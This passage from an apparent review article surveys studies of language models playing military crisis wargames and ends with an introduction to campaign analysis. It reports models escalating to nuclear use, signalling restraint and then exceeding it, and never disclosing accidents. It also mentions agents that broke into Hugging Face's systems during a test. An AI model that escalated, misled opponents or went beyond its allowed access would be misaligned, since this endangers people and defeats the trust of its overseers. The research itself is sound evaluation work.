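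Lamparth and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on whether such a system can stand in for people. In the first, they described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, then every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. That is a serious failing, since one purpose of a human game is to see how different people handle the same problem. Snow Globe's hawks and doves did behave differently, but their personas specified what policy to pursue. In the second test, the researchers ran the game with and without the President's priorities in the briefing. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalating. GPT-4 and GPT-4o only became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. The models may have given more weight to protecting American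 lives, which came first on the list.

Of the human expert teams that acted aggressively on the first move, 94 per cent did so again on the second. Of those that first acted to de-escalate, 65 per cent then turned aggressive, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The gap between the human teams and GPT-4 is within the margin of error. Most human teams escalated at some point in this scenario, so when a model often escalates in a game without human players, the game itself may be part of the reason.

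### Repeated and reworded questions

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) examined how much language models' advice varies when the crisis stays the same. They gave five models a slightly altered version of the Taiwan Strait game and asked for recommendations in free text, as an adviser in a real headquarters would give them, rather than choices from a list of options.

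To measure this, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs. A program called BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches similar words across the two answers, and returns a similarity *B* from about 0 to 1. The inconsistency score is the average of 1 − *B* across the pairs. Identical answers score 0, while "I like apples" and "she dislikes driving" score 1.

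Shrivastava and colleagues first calibrated the scale on ordinary question-and-answer texts. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and reordering sentences produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible produced 0.37. They treated two answers as differing at least partly in substance if the score was above 0.25.

All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one answer to the next. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The answers became somewhat more alike after the crisis had progressed and the model had a specific event to respond to. Turning off the randomness in the models' word choice did not make their advice reliably consistent, because for most models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could then alter the advice more than the randomness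 had.

The score measures how inconsistent a model's answers are, not how escalatory. One answer might propose talks at the United Nations and another a private call to Beijing, and the two would count as inconsistent though both are peaceful. The study does show that a single answer is a poor guide to what a model will recommend, which makes the sudden changes in Rivera's games less surprising.

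A benchmark can average over this variation by asking many questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) has 66,473. It was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. The researchers produced the questions by changing the countries named in 400 scenarios written by specialists. A hundred of the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest covered intervention, cooperation and alliances.

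Each question in the benchmark describes a dispute and offers two or three courses of action, with no game or opponent. Attacks, blockades, clashes and declarations of war count as escalation. When there are three options, the middle one is a threat or a show of force. Jensen and colleagues also place cyber operations in the middle, following research that treats them as falling short of force. Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, give cyberattacks as an example of their more escalatory actions. A decision to hack a neighbour's power grid could therefore count as moderate in one study and aggressive in the other.

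Jensen and colleagues tested seven models released around 2024. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also treated countries differently, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the models are most aggressive when they play the United States. A model that plays China as a red force might therefore be too mild an opponent.

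The benchmark has no correct answers, as its authors point out, because a willingness to use force may be right in one dispute and reckless in another. It can rank models and expose a bias that depends on a country's name, but it can't show how a model would behave on the tenth turn of a crisis, after an opponent has lied to it.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, designed an experiment, published in February 2026, to capture that kind of history between opponents. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair met in six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

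The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army and a leader who is willing to take risks. Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move, and then produce a signal stating what they intend to do and the action they will actually take. Both sides decide at the same time and see each other's signals only after the turn ends, so a signal can help or hurt a state's reputation but can't warn the opponent about the move it accompanies.

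GPT-5.2 acted at or near the level it had signalled on 75 per cent of turns, Claude on 72 per cent and Gemini on 50 per cent. Claude reliably matched its signals at low levels of conflict. But when it chose actions between 200 and 500 on the ladder, a range that includes nuclear demonstrations and tactical strikes, it went beyond its signal 70 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it when the stakes are high. The pattern is real, but it is harder to establish whether the model planned it.

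The software also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything higher, the software could replace its move with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the risk of miscalculation the model had reported. Only the side whose move was replaced was informed. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing accidents, but none ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents usually interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

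### Threats, tactical strikes and strategic war

Payne reports, as percentages, how often each model reached each of four levels of the escalation ladder. Each model occupied 14 seats, 12 against rivals and 2 against itself, so his percentages convert into the counts given here.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% (14) | 100% (14) | 93% (13) |
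| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 86% (12) | 79% (11) | 64% (9) |
| Strategic threat or above (850+) | 64% (9) | 29% (4) | 36% (5) |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% (0) | 7% (1) | 14% (2) |
| Strategic nuclear war by choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the three strategic nuclear wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt warned that the enemy might launch within hours and that the side striking first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached the top rung twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other. Some footnotes in the paper say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, but the main text is clear that it did not.

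In the second accident, the software's random draw turned GPT-5.2's chosen nuclear strikes into an attack on cities. GPT-5.2 had spent much of that game threatening more than it did. On turn 18, for example, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but carried out a conventional assault (80). On turn 19 it both signalled and chose 725, and its reasoning described strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Those strikes would still have been a large use of nuclear weapons, but the record shows an action of 1000, which could be misread as a deliberate surprise attack.

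In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling or something higher. Payne reports the same figure for games in which at least one side made a move at 450 or above, which he describes as tactical nuclear use. He applies this label too broadly, because the category also includes the threat against cities at 850 and the final warning at 950, neither of which involves firing a weapon. Payne notes that models issued strategic threats three times before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold.

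Accidents also make it unclear which models chose to cross the 450 line, because Payne separates chosen moves from accidental ones only at the top of the ladder. An accident that raises "nuclear posturing" (175), which means moving tactical weapons forward, by three rungs turns it into a tactical strike. It is therefore safest to say that in 20 of the 21 games at least one model used a nuclear weapon, threatened to destroy cities or was pushed to that level by the software. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself in a dispute over alliances, which lasted 40 turns without either side going past nuclear signalling. Even with these corrections, the models were far readier to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945.

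Opponents de-escalated after only about 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a visible next move. The share was lower after actions at 450 or above, at 18 per cent according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix.

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. Eight of the 30 options involved some form of accommodation, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and the models used none of them in more than 600 individual choices. They did sometimes pull back. The mildest action they took was "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, and they chose it 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time.

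### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended at a fixed turn between 12 and 20, and the side holding more territory then won. Excluding games in which a model played itself, GPT-5.2 won 0 per cent of the open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline, while Claude won 100 per cent and 33 per cent respectively.

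These percentages come from very few games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Three of those four losses were to Claude, the strongest player in games without a deadline. But the mix of opponents can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.2 won all three of its games against Claude that had a deadline.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is better evidence than its results. In open-ended games, its median peak level was 175, and it crossed the 450 line in one of six seats. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, and it crossed the line in all eight seats. That is a large shift, even for so small a sample. Its reasoning on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits fits this pattern. It wrote that it was behind, that "there is no future turn to recover", and that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. It then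 ordered a tactical strike and won.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the deadline because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack. In another, the leader was told that losing would mean the end of the regime and that "all options must be considered". A clean test would run the same story with and without a time limit. Until somebody does that, the result supports a broader conclusion, that a model which looks restrained in one kind of crisis may not be restrained in another. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be restrained.

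### One decision, nine models, four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) came closer to changing one thing at a time. Touchent wrote nine rounds of a crisis in advance and asked the model only for the tenth and last move, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 launches nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha, which is already armed. Beta has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike.

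Launching always guarantees victory in this design, but how much Alpha needs to launch varies. Alpha is losing and can win no other way in the "desperate" version, level with its opponent in the "balanced" version, and about to win anyway in the "dominant" version. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The English launch rates are listed below, along with the Japanese rate for the dominant version.

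| Model | Desperate | Balanced | Dominant | Dominant, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
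| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

Launching in the dominant version is the most disturbing choice because it destroys a defenceless opponent and gains only certainty. Four models launched in this version every time in English. Two of the Claude models rarely or never did, and Opus launched only when it was the only way to win.

GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's test, but in Payne's games it never chose the top rung of the escalation ladder, even when facing defeat. Payne's opponents could strike back, and his top rung explicitly means striking cities, while Touchent's prompt describes a board game with a winning move that carries no penalty. These differences would matter to a person too. Each result depends on the rules of its experiment, so neither is the model's general launch rate.

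The language results support the same point more strongly, since only the language changed. With Japanese prompts, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the balanced version fell from 93 to 17 per cent. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English, used the dominant version, and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. He suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the experience of the survivors, leads the model to think about victims. Its Japanese answers did mention moral costs that were not in the prompt. The models that launched almost every time in English did so in every language.

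In Touchent's main experiment, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs of the dominant version. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to write out all analysis in English. Lamparth and colleagues had also found that models became more aggressive when they wrote a discussion before deciding. Rivera's and Payne's agents always had to write down their reasoning before they acted. This requirement, which researchers add in order to understand the model's choices, may therefore cause part of the escalation in those games. The evidence is thin, since Touchent tried the instruction with one model in one scenario, but the idea would be easy to test.

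The table lists the studies in order of publication. "Escalation" means something different in almost every row.

| Study | Models | Design | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat, GPT-4-Base | Eight AI nations, 14 days, 27 actions, three scenarios, ten runs each | Weighted count of actions, from −2 to 60 each | Initial escalation by all models; frequent nuclear strikes only by the base model |
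| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | US–China crisis, two moves, 21 actions; 214 experts in 48 teams, 80 simulated games per set-up | Frequency of each action; aggressive minus de-escalatory actions | No significant difference from experts on 16, 10 and 9 actions; players' described personalities had no effect |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Free-text advice in a similar crisis, 20 answers per simulation | Average difference in meaning between answers (not escalation) | Advice differed in substance for all models |
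| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B | 400 scenarios, 66,473 questions, no opponent | Choice among two or three graded options | Large differences between models; often milder advice for China and Russia |
| Payne, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 two-player nuclear crises, 329 turns, 30 options, random accidents | Ladder from −95 to 1000 | Moves at 450 or above in 95% of games; one chosen strategic war and two accidental ones; no concessions |
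| Touchent, 2026 | Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | One final move against a defenceless opponent, four languages, 30 runs per condition | Share of runs with a nuclear launch | From 0% to 100% in English, depending on model and scenario; far fewer launches by some models in Japanese |

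## What the escalation results are evidence of

Researchers offer three kinds of explanation for why language models escalate in simulated crises. A model may have learned from its training text to favour coercion. The game may give it a goal that escalation helps it reach. Or the available moves, the deadline or the scoring may lead the model to escalate when it otherwise would not. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and more than one could be true.

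### A disposition learned from strategic writing

Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training text. The best-known writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, explored threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to live with a defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments add to this imbalance because deterrence requires adversaries to believe a threat, so official statements overstate the willingness to carry it out. Officials question such threats in closed meetings that rarely enter the public record. Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible but acknowledge that how a model weighs these influences is very uncertain.

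Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, has a similar suspicion. The Decoder quotes her complaining that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Her team thinks wars leave more text behind than crises that end peacefully. The article's example of a neglected peaceful ending, the Cuban Missile Crisis, is a poor one because historians have written about it at length. But Schneider says her team doesn't really know why the models behave this way.

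One complication for this explanation is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a model that copied the historical record would show restraint. For the explanation to hold, the models would have to be following the strategists' theories instead. Training text can override the situation in a game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran and described in War on the Rocks, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They call this "recitation".

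Touchent's finding that some models launched far less often in Japanese is the best evidence that the training text influences their behaviour, since only the language changed. But the variation between models suggests that the text isn't the whole explanation. Developers presumably train on much the same public writing about nuclear strategy, yet in a single English scenario Touchent's launch rates ran from 0 to 100 per cent. Something later in training probably matters too, but the evidence conflicts on whether it makes models more or less likely to escalate. Panda and Reddie find it reasonable to suppose, as Payne does, that training on human feedback makes models escalate. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI stresses that the most escalatory model in Rivera's experiment was the only one without such training.

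A direct test would change only the training text. Researchers could train one copy of an open model further on histories of negotiated settlements and another on deterrence theory, then have both play the same crisis. Panda and Reddie suggest that nuclear strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models learn from it. That would also change the training text, but slowly and without a control group.

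### An aim that rewards escalation

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, propose that the game's objectives cause the escalation. They put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute and a military crisis under way. In the first set-up, the players chose their own agendas and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

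League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and say that the results "cannot distinguish between these explanations". Their caution is justified because, if "a few" means three, three games without a nuclear strike are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true strike rate as high as 63 per cent. They also don't state whether Red kept its new weapons in the third set-up. If it did, the aim may have mattered only in combination with the weapons.

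Other experiments partly support the idea. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a player trying to win had a reason to escalate. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions against applying his findings to the real world because his scenarios were extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation. But the aim can't be the whole explanation. Touchent gave nine models the same aim and path to victory, and they behaved very differently. Rivera's game rewarded disarmament, yet every model built up its forces.

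League and Dawson go too far when they write that if the game's structure is responsible for the escalation, the earlier studies measured "the harness, not the models". Real governments have aims, and an official who consults an AI adviser during a border crisis will probably tell it what the government wants. A model that behaves peacefully until somebody asks it to win a dispute would be dangerous in that job. Such a finding would change the remedy, because the official could word the aim differently, but it wouldn't remove the risk.

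### Menus, deadlines and referees

The menu of options doesn't explain why Payne's models never made a concession, although a menu of mostly forceful options can push players towards force. A player choosing at random would have picked one of the eight conciliatory options about 160 times in 600 decisions. The menu may still have affected which violent options the models chose, or how quickly they reached them.

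Turns also encourage action. League and Dawson observe that wargames, unlike reality, give players a strong bias towards doing something. A government in a crisis can wait for a week, but a player prompted for a move each turn will usually make one. Deadlines add to this pressure and may explain why GPT-5.2 became so much more aggressive in some of Payne's games, although the stories in those games also differed.

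Letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu gives the referee more influence, because somebody has to decide what each move achieves. Epstein found that a panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 decisions on whether an action succeeded. Most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8, and the overall success rate would not have revealed the problem. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared. A crisis game's results could be equally fragile if the outbreak of war depends on whether one sabotage attempt succeeds. League and Dawson used free-form moves, so their results may partly reflect how their games resolved those moves.

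### An experiment that could separate the causes

League and Dawson propose to test one fixed version of one model in one scenario, varying only the two features they could not separate. Players would either choose their own goals or receive them from the game, and would either write their moves freely or pick from a menu. If a single cause were responsible for all the escalation, the four conditions would look like this:

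| Condition | Disposition of the model | Aim | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goals, free text | High | Low | Low |
| Told to win the dispute, free text | High | High | Low |
| Own goals, menu | High | Low | High |
| Told to win the dispute, menu | High | High | High |

Real results would probably be messier. For example, a menu might matter only when the player has an aggressive aim, in which case the second and fourth rows would differ but the first and third would not.

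League and Dawson estimate that the test needs a few hundred runs, which seems about right. If nuclear use rises from 30 per cent of games in one condition to 50 per cent in another, researchers need roughly 90 games in each condition, or 360 across all four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The design needs three additions. The first is a peaceful aim, such as keeping the border where it is without a war. Without it, researchers can't tell whether models escalate because they have an aim or because the aim is to win. The second is a fair menu, which researchers could build from the moves players write in the free-text games. Human judges could then rate all the moves on one scale without knowing which condition they came from. The third is more models, each playing every condition, to show whether one model escalates under every aim while another does so only when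 told to win. Even this larger experiment would not show where a disposition came from, so the separate test of training text would still be necessary.

### Why a thousand runs don't remove a bias

When a model stands in for people in a study of human decisions, the measured escalation rate has three parts:

measured rate = human rate + model bias + chance error

Running more games reduces only the chance error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of games. League and Dawson compare repeating a biased measurement to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Suppose human leaders would order a nuclear strike in 5 per cent of crises of a certain kind, and a model does so in 60 per cent. The measured rate will usually fall within about ten percentage points of 60 after 100 games, and within about three after 1,000. It will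 not move towards 5, because the model's bias of 55 points stays the same however many games are run.

Running several companies' models can show how much their biases differ, but it can't remove a bias they share. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training text, the models learned from the same strategists, and an average over ten of them would still lean towards coercion.

The models' results have to be compared with something outside the models, and for nuclear war there is no record to use. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players. Comparing a model with optimal play shows whether it is good at the game, but not whether it plays like a human. In a historical crisis, a model may recite what it learned in training. Human players are the most relevant comparison, but Panda and Reddie report, from anecdotal evidence,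 that people in wargames also overstate leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons, so a model could match human players closely and still be wrong about a real crisis.

### Studies that reduced escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with methods any user could apply. They rebuilt the neutral scenario from Rivera's experiment and had Mistral-7B, a small open model with limited safety training, play all eight nations. They then changed either the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, or fewer than 50 words of the roughly 1,800-word prompt. They ran each version ten times.

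| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what researchers know about escalation had very little effect, but telling it to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting reduced violent actions by more than 80 per cent. That instruction also eliminated nuclear strikes, although the unmodified model had carried out only about six across ten games. Crises tended to get worse even with the instruction. The average escalation score on the last day was 6.5 with it and 11.1 without it.

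Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They deliberately chose a weak model and argue that better ones should be easier to control. That may be true, but they did not test it. Rivera and colleagues had changed their own prompts without a significant effect, and Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models even with the temperature at zero. An instruction to reason can also backfire. Claude Sonnet launched more often when Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English. The subject a model has to reason about may matter more than whether it reasons.

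Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives either, so a government that conceded everything on the first day would do very well on their scale. For an adviser, the useful result would be less escalation without much harm to the government's aims. For a red force, a lower score may be a defect, because a model told to look for peaceful options could be a poor imitation of an adversary that doesn't.

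Designers can also write restraint into the adversary. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had defence attachés from NATO countries play an Arctic crisis against a Russian side run by AI. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a system with weighted priorities, institutional influences and limits on escalation meant to reflect Russia's. If such an adversary holds back, the restraint may come from the weights its designers chose, and the quality of the game is limited by their knowledge of Russia.

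All of these methods show that escalation depends heavily on instructions and settings. This is evidence against a fixed disposition to escalate, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a different instruction can raise escalation just as easily.

### What a game without humans says about human war

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models reveal little about human judgement, and this objection would hold even if the models were not too aggressive. They value a wargame for showing how people reach decisions, for instance which intelligence they ignore or whether working in a team makes them more cautious. A model could choose the same moves as a human team but reach them in a different way. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a similar argument from 1979, in which Brewer and Blair argued that computer simulations of crisis decisions could mislead policymakers because they fail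 to capture the complexity of real ones.

Cohen doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game, in which players argue for why their moves should succeed, as well as experts do. She thinks that models look for the best way to reach a set goal, while people play for survival and care about the stability of the world around them. She cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, faced with a task she calls impossible, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. That happened in a cybersecurity test, which is very different from a diplomatic crisis, so it proves little about wargames. Her broader point fits Payne's results better, since his models treated losing territory as something to avoid at almost any risk. But people don't always put stability first in games either, and most of the human teams in the study by Lamparth and colleagues acted aggressively at some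 point.

One set of results points the other way. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analyst reports that nuclear use in AI simulations was most likely when the stakes were "critical but not existential", that it usually stayed limited, and that decisive victories were rare. He reached similar conclusions through table-top exercises with people. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because he drew both sets of conclusions and may have brought the same assumptions to each method.

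Payne writes that AI games would become a powerful tool for exploring crises if researchers could establish where models do and do not imitate human reasoning. Researchers have not yet done this, and until they do, a game between models can suggest a path to war that human experts had overlooked, but not how likely that path is.

League and Dawson would widen the definition of wargaming from the study of human cognition to that of "decision-maker cognition", which would cover people and AI systems working together. An article for the European Leadership Network makes a related case for using wargames to study how AI advice affects nuclear decisions. That advice could influence how leaders see a problem and which options they notice, even if a human always makes the final choice.

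The most useful application of the escalation results seems to be testing how an AI adviser affects human decisions. Researchers could randomly assign human teams to have no AI adviser, a cautious one or an aggressive one, and give every team the same crisis. If the teams with the aggressive adviser escalated more, the model's disposition would matter for human war even though the model is nothing like a human. If those teams ignored its advice, the alarming results from games between models would matter less.

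### A safety case before use

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper takes a stricter position than *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), which emphasised how close models were coming to expert strategic planning. The two positions are compatible, since officials are more likely to rely on a capable planner.

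Matlin names five ways in which such games fail. The illustrations here are not his:

- **Decision laundering:** a ministry that already wants to send troops presents the choice as the result of a game.
- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can reconstruct why the AI referee let an attack succeed.
- **Role collapse:** models playing rival leaders start to think and speak alike.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** both sides order modest moves, and the referee's account turns them into a war.
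- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the AI adversary never tries the unusual move that a real one would.

Earlier experiments show signs of several of these. Lamparth's simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same decisions, and in League and Dawson's experiment, the simulated France kept marching into Russia. Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in these settings. For now, he would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. These tests can expose failures, but passing them is not enough to make a safety case.

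Part of the work would be computing. Epstein made more than 5,600 calls to AI judges to examine the refereeing of nine games with scripted players. That is a modest amount of computing, but checking whether the rulings were correct would take subject experts, who are scarce. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 of them to study a single crisis with two moves.

Researchers would also need to repeat the work when a company updates its model. League and Dawson suggest storing models locally so that they don't change during a study, which would also help with classified scenarios. But researchers would then lose access to the most advanced models, which may be the ones that officials consult. League and Dawson think few institutions have the computing power, classified information and access to senior leaders that serious research would require.

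For some uses, no amount of money may be enough at present. Researchers from the project that compared models with human experts wrote in a Carnegie Council article (2024) that military use requires, at a bare minimum, guarantees about a model's behaviour, and that current methods cannot provide them. If a safety case had to include such guarantees, Matlin's demand would amount to a ban on using these games to inform policy.

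A more practical version would match the evidence required to the AI system's role. A tool that transcribes the discussion needs a check on its errors, while a system that plays the enemy and judges the results needs far more evidence. League and Dawson argue that AI players should have to play as well as humans, not perfectly, and most human wargames would fail a demanding safety case too. That comparison is fair for a single seminar game, but it is less reassuring when an AI system plays hundreds of games, because the same mistake can affect every game and the number of runs makes the result look more trustworthy.

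## Campaign analysis and how it produces numbers for weapons

A wargame can suggest that a blockade would fail, but a naval staff has to calculate how many escorts each convoy needs. Campaign analysis is the method for making such calculations across a whole operation. In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman (2021) noted that security scholars used the method widely but had never formally defined it. By their definition, an analyst answers a question about military operations by building a model and applying methods that keep uncertainty under control. MORS's *Campaign Analysis*, a professional society's description of the field, adds that these operations last from days to months, cover at least a whole country or several of its provinces, and involve many kinds of forces.

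Tecott and Halterman divide campaign analysis into six steps. For the blockaded island, an analyst first selects a question, such as whether enough food can arrive over ninety days. The analyst then sets out a scenario, specifying where the blockading ships wait and which countries have joined the war. The third step is to build a model that uses sailings and attacks to calculate how many cargoes are delivered, and the fourth is to assign a value to every quantity in it. The fifth step is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes those values to see whether the answer changes. The last step is to present the results. In *Building Militaries*, Tecott describes how she and Halterman used the method to repeat and extend two earlier studies, one on whether NATO could have stopped a Soviet-led armoured breakthrough and one on whether China's nuclear forces would survive an attack.

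Unlike a wargame, a campaign analysis has no players, but the two methods have supported each other for over a century. In 1902 an American naval lieutenant, J. V. Chase, worked out equations for gunfire between fleets so that the Naval War College could calculate the results of battles in its wargames, including which ships sank. The players chose where to steam and whom to fight.

### One exchange of missiles

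Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the modern counterpart of Chase's equations. His salvo model, which Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, set out in full, describes two groups of ships that fire all their missiles at each other at once. It covers one battle, so a campaign model would use it as a component and add voyages, repairs and supplies. It is also simple enough to work by hand. Haug (2004), in *Using Hughes' Salvo Model to Examine Ship Characteristics in Surface Warfare*, gives the equations as:

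ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

Force A escorts the convoy and force B blockades the island. ΔA and ΔB are the numbers of ships that A and B lose. A lost ship is "out of action", meaning it can no longer fight, though it may still float. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Escort ships | 4 |
| B | Blockading ships | 5 |
| α | Well-aimed missiles fired by each escort | 3 |
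| β | Well-aimed missiles fired by each blockader | 4 |
| a₃ | Incoming missiles each escort can stop | 3 |
| b₃ | Incoming missiles each blockader can stop | 1 |
| a₁ | Hits that put an escort out of action | 2 |
| b₁ | Hits that put a blockader out of action | 2 |

The escorts fire 4 × 3 = 12 missiles. The blockaders stop 5 of them, and the other 7 put 7 / 2 = 3.5 ships out of action. At the same moment, the blockaders fire 5 × 4 = 20 missiles. The escorts stop 12, and the other 8 put all four escorts out of action. The blockade holds, with the equivalent of 1.5 ships left.

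The half ship comes from Hughes's assumption that damage reduces a ship's fighting power in proportion to the hits it takes. He also assumes that every ship can reach every enemy, that each side spreads its missiles evenly, and that defences stop every well-aimed missile until they run out of capacity.

Now change only a₃, the number of missiles that each escort can stop.

| a₃ | Missiles stopped | Hits on escorts | Escorts lost | Blockaders lost |
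|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 of 4 | 3.5 of 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 of 4 | 3.5 of 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 3.5 of 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 3.5 of 5 |

The outcome reverses between a₃ = 3 and a₃ = 4. If each escort can stop four missiles, two escorts survive the first exchange and destroy the remaining blockaders in a second without further loss. Hughes judges such contests by the fractional exchange ratio, the fraction of B that A destroys divided by the fraction of A that B destroys. A is winning when the ratio is above 1. At a₃ = 4 the ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The two fractions are equal when (20 − 4a₃) / 8 = 0.7, so the break-even value is 3.6 missiles per ship.

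### Two questions with the same arithmetic

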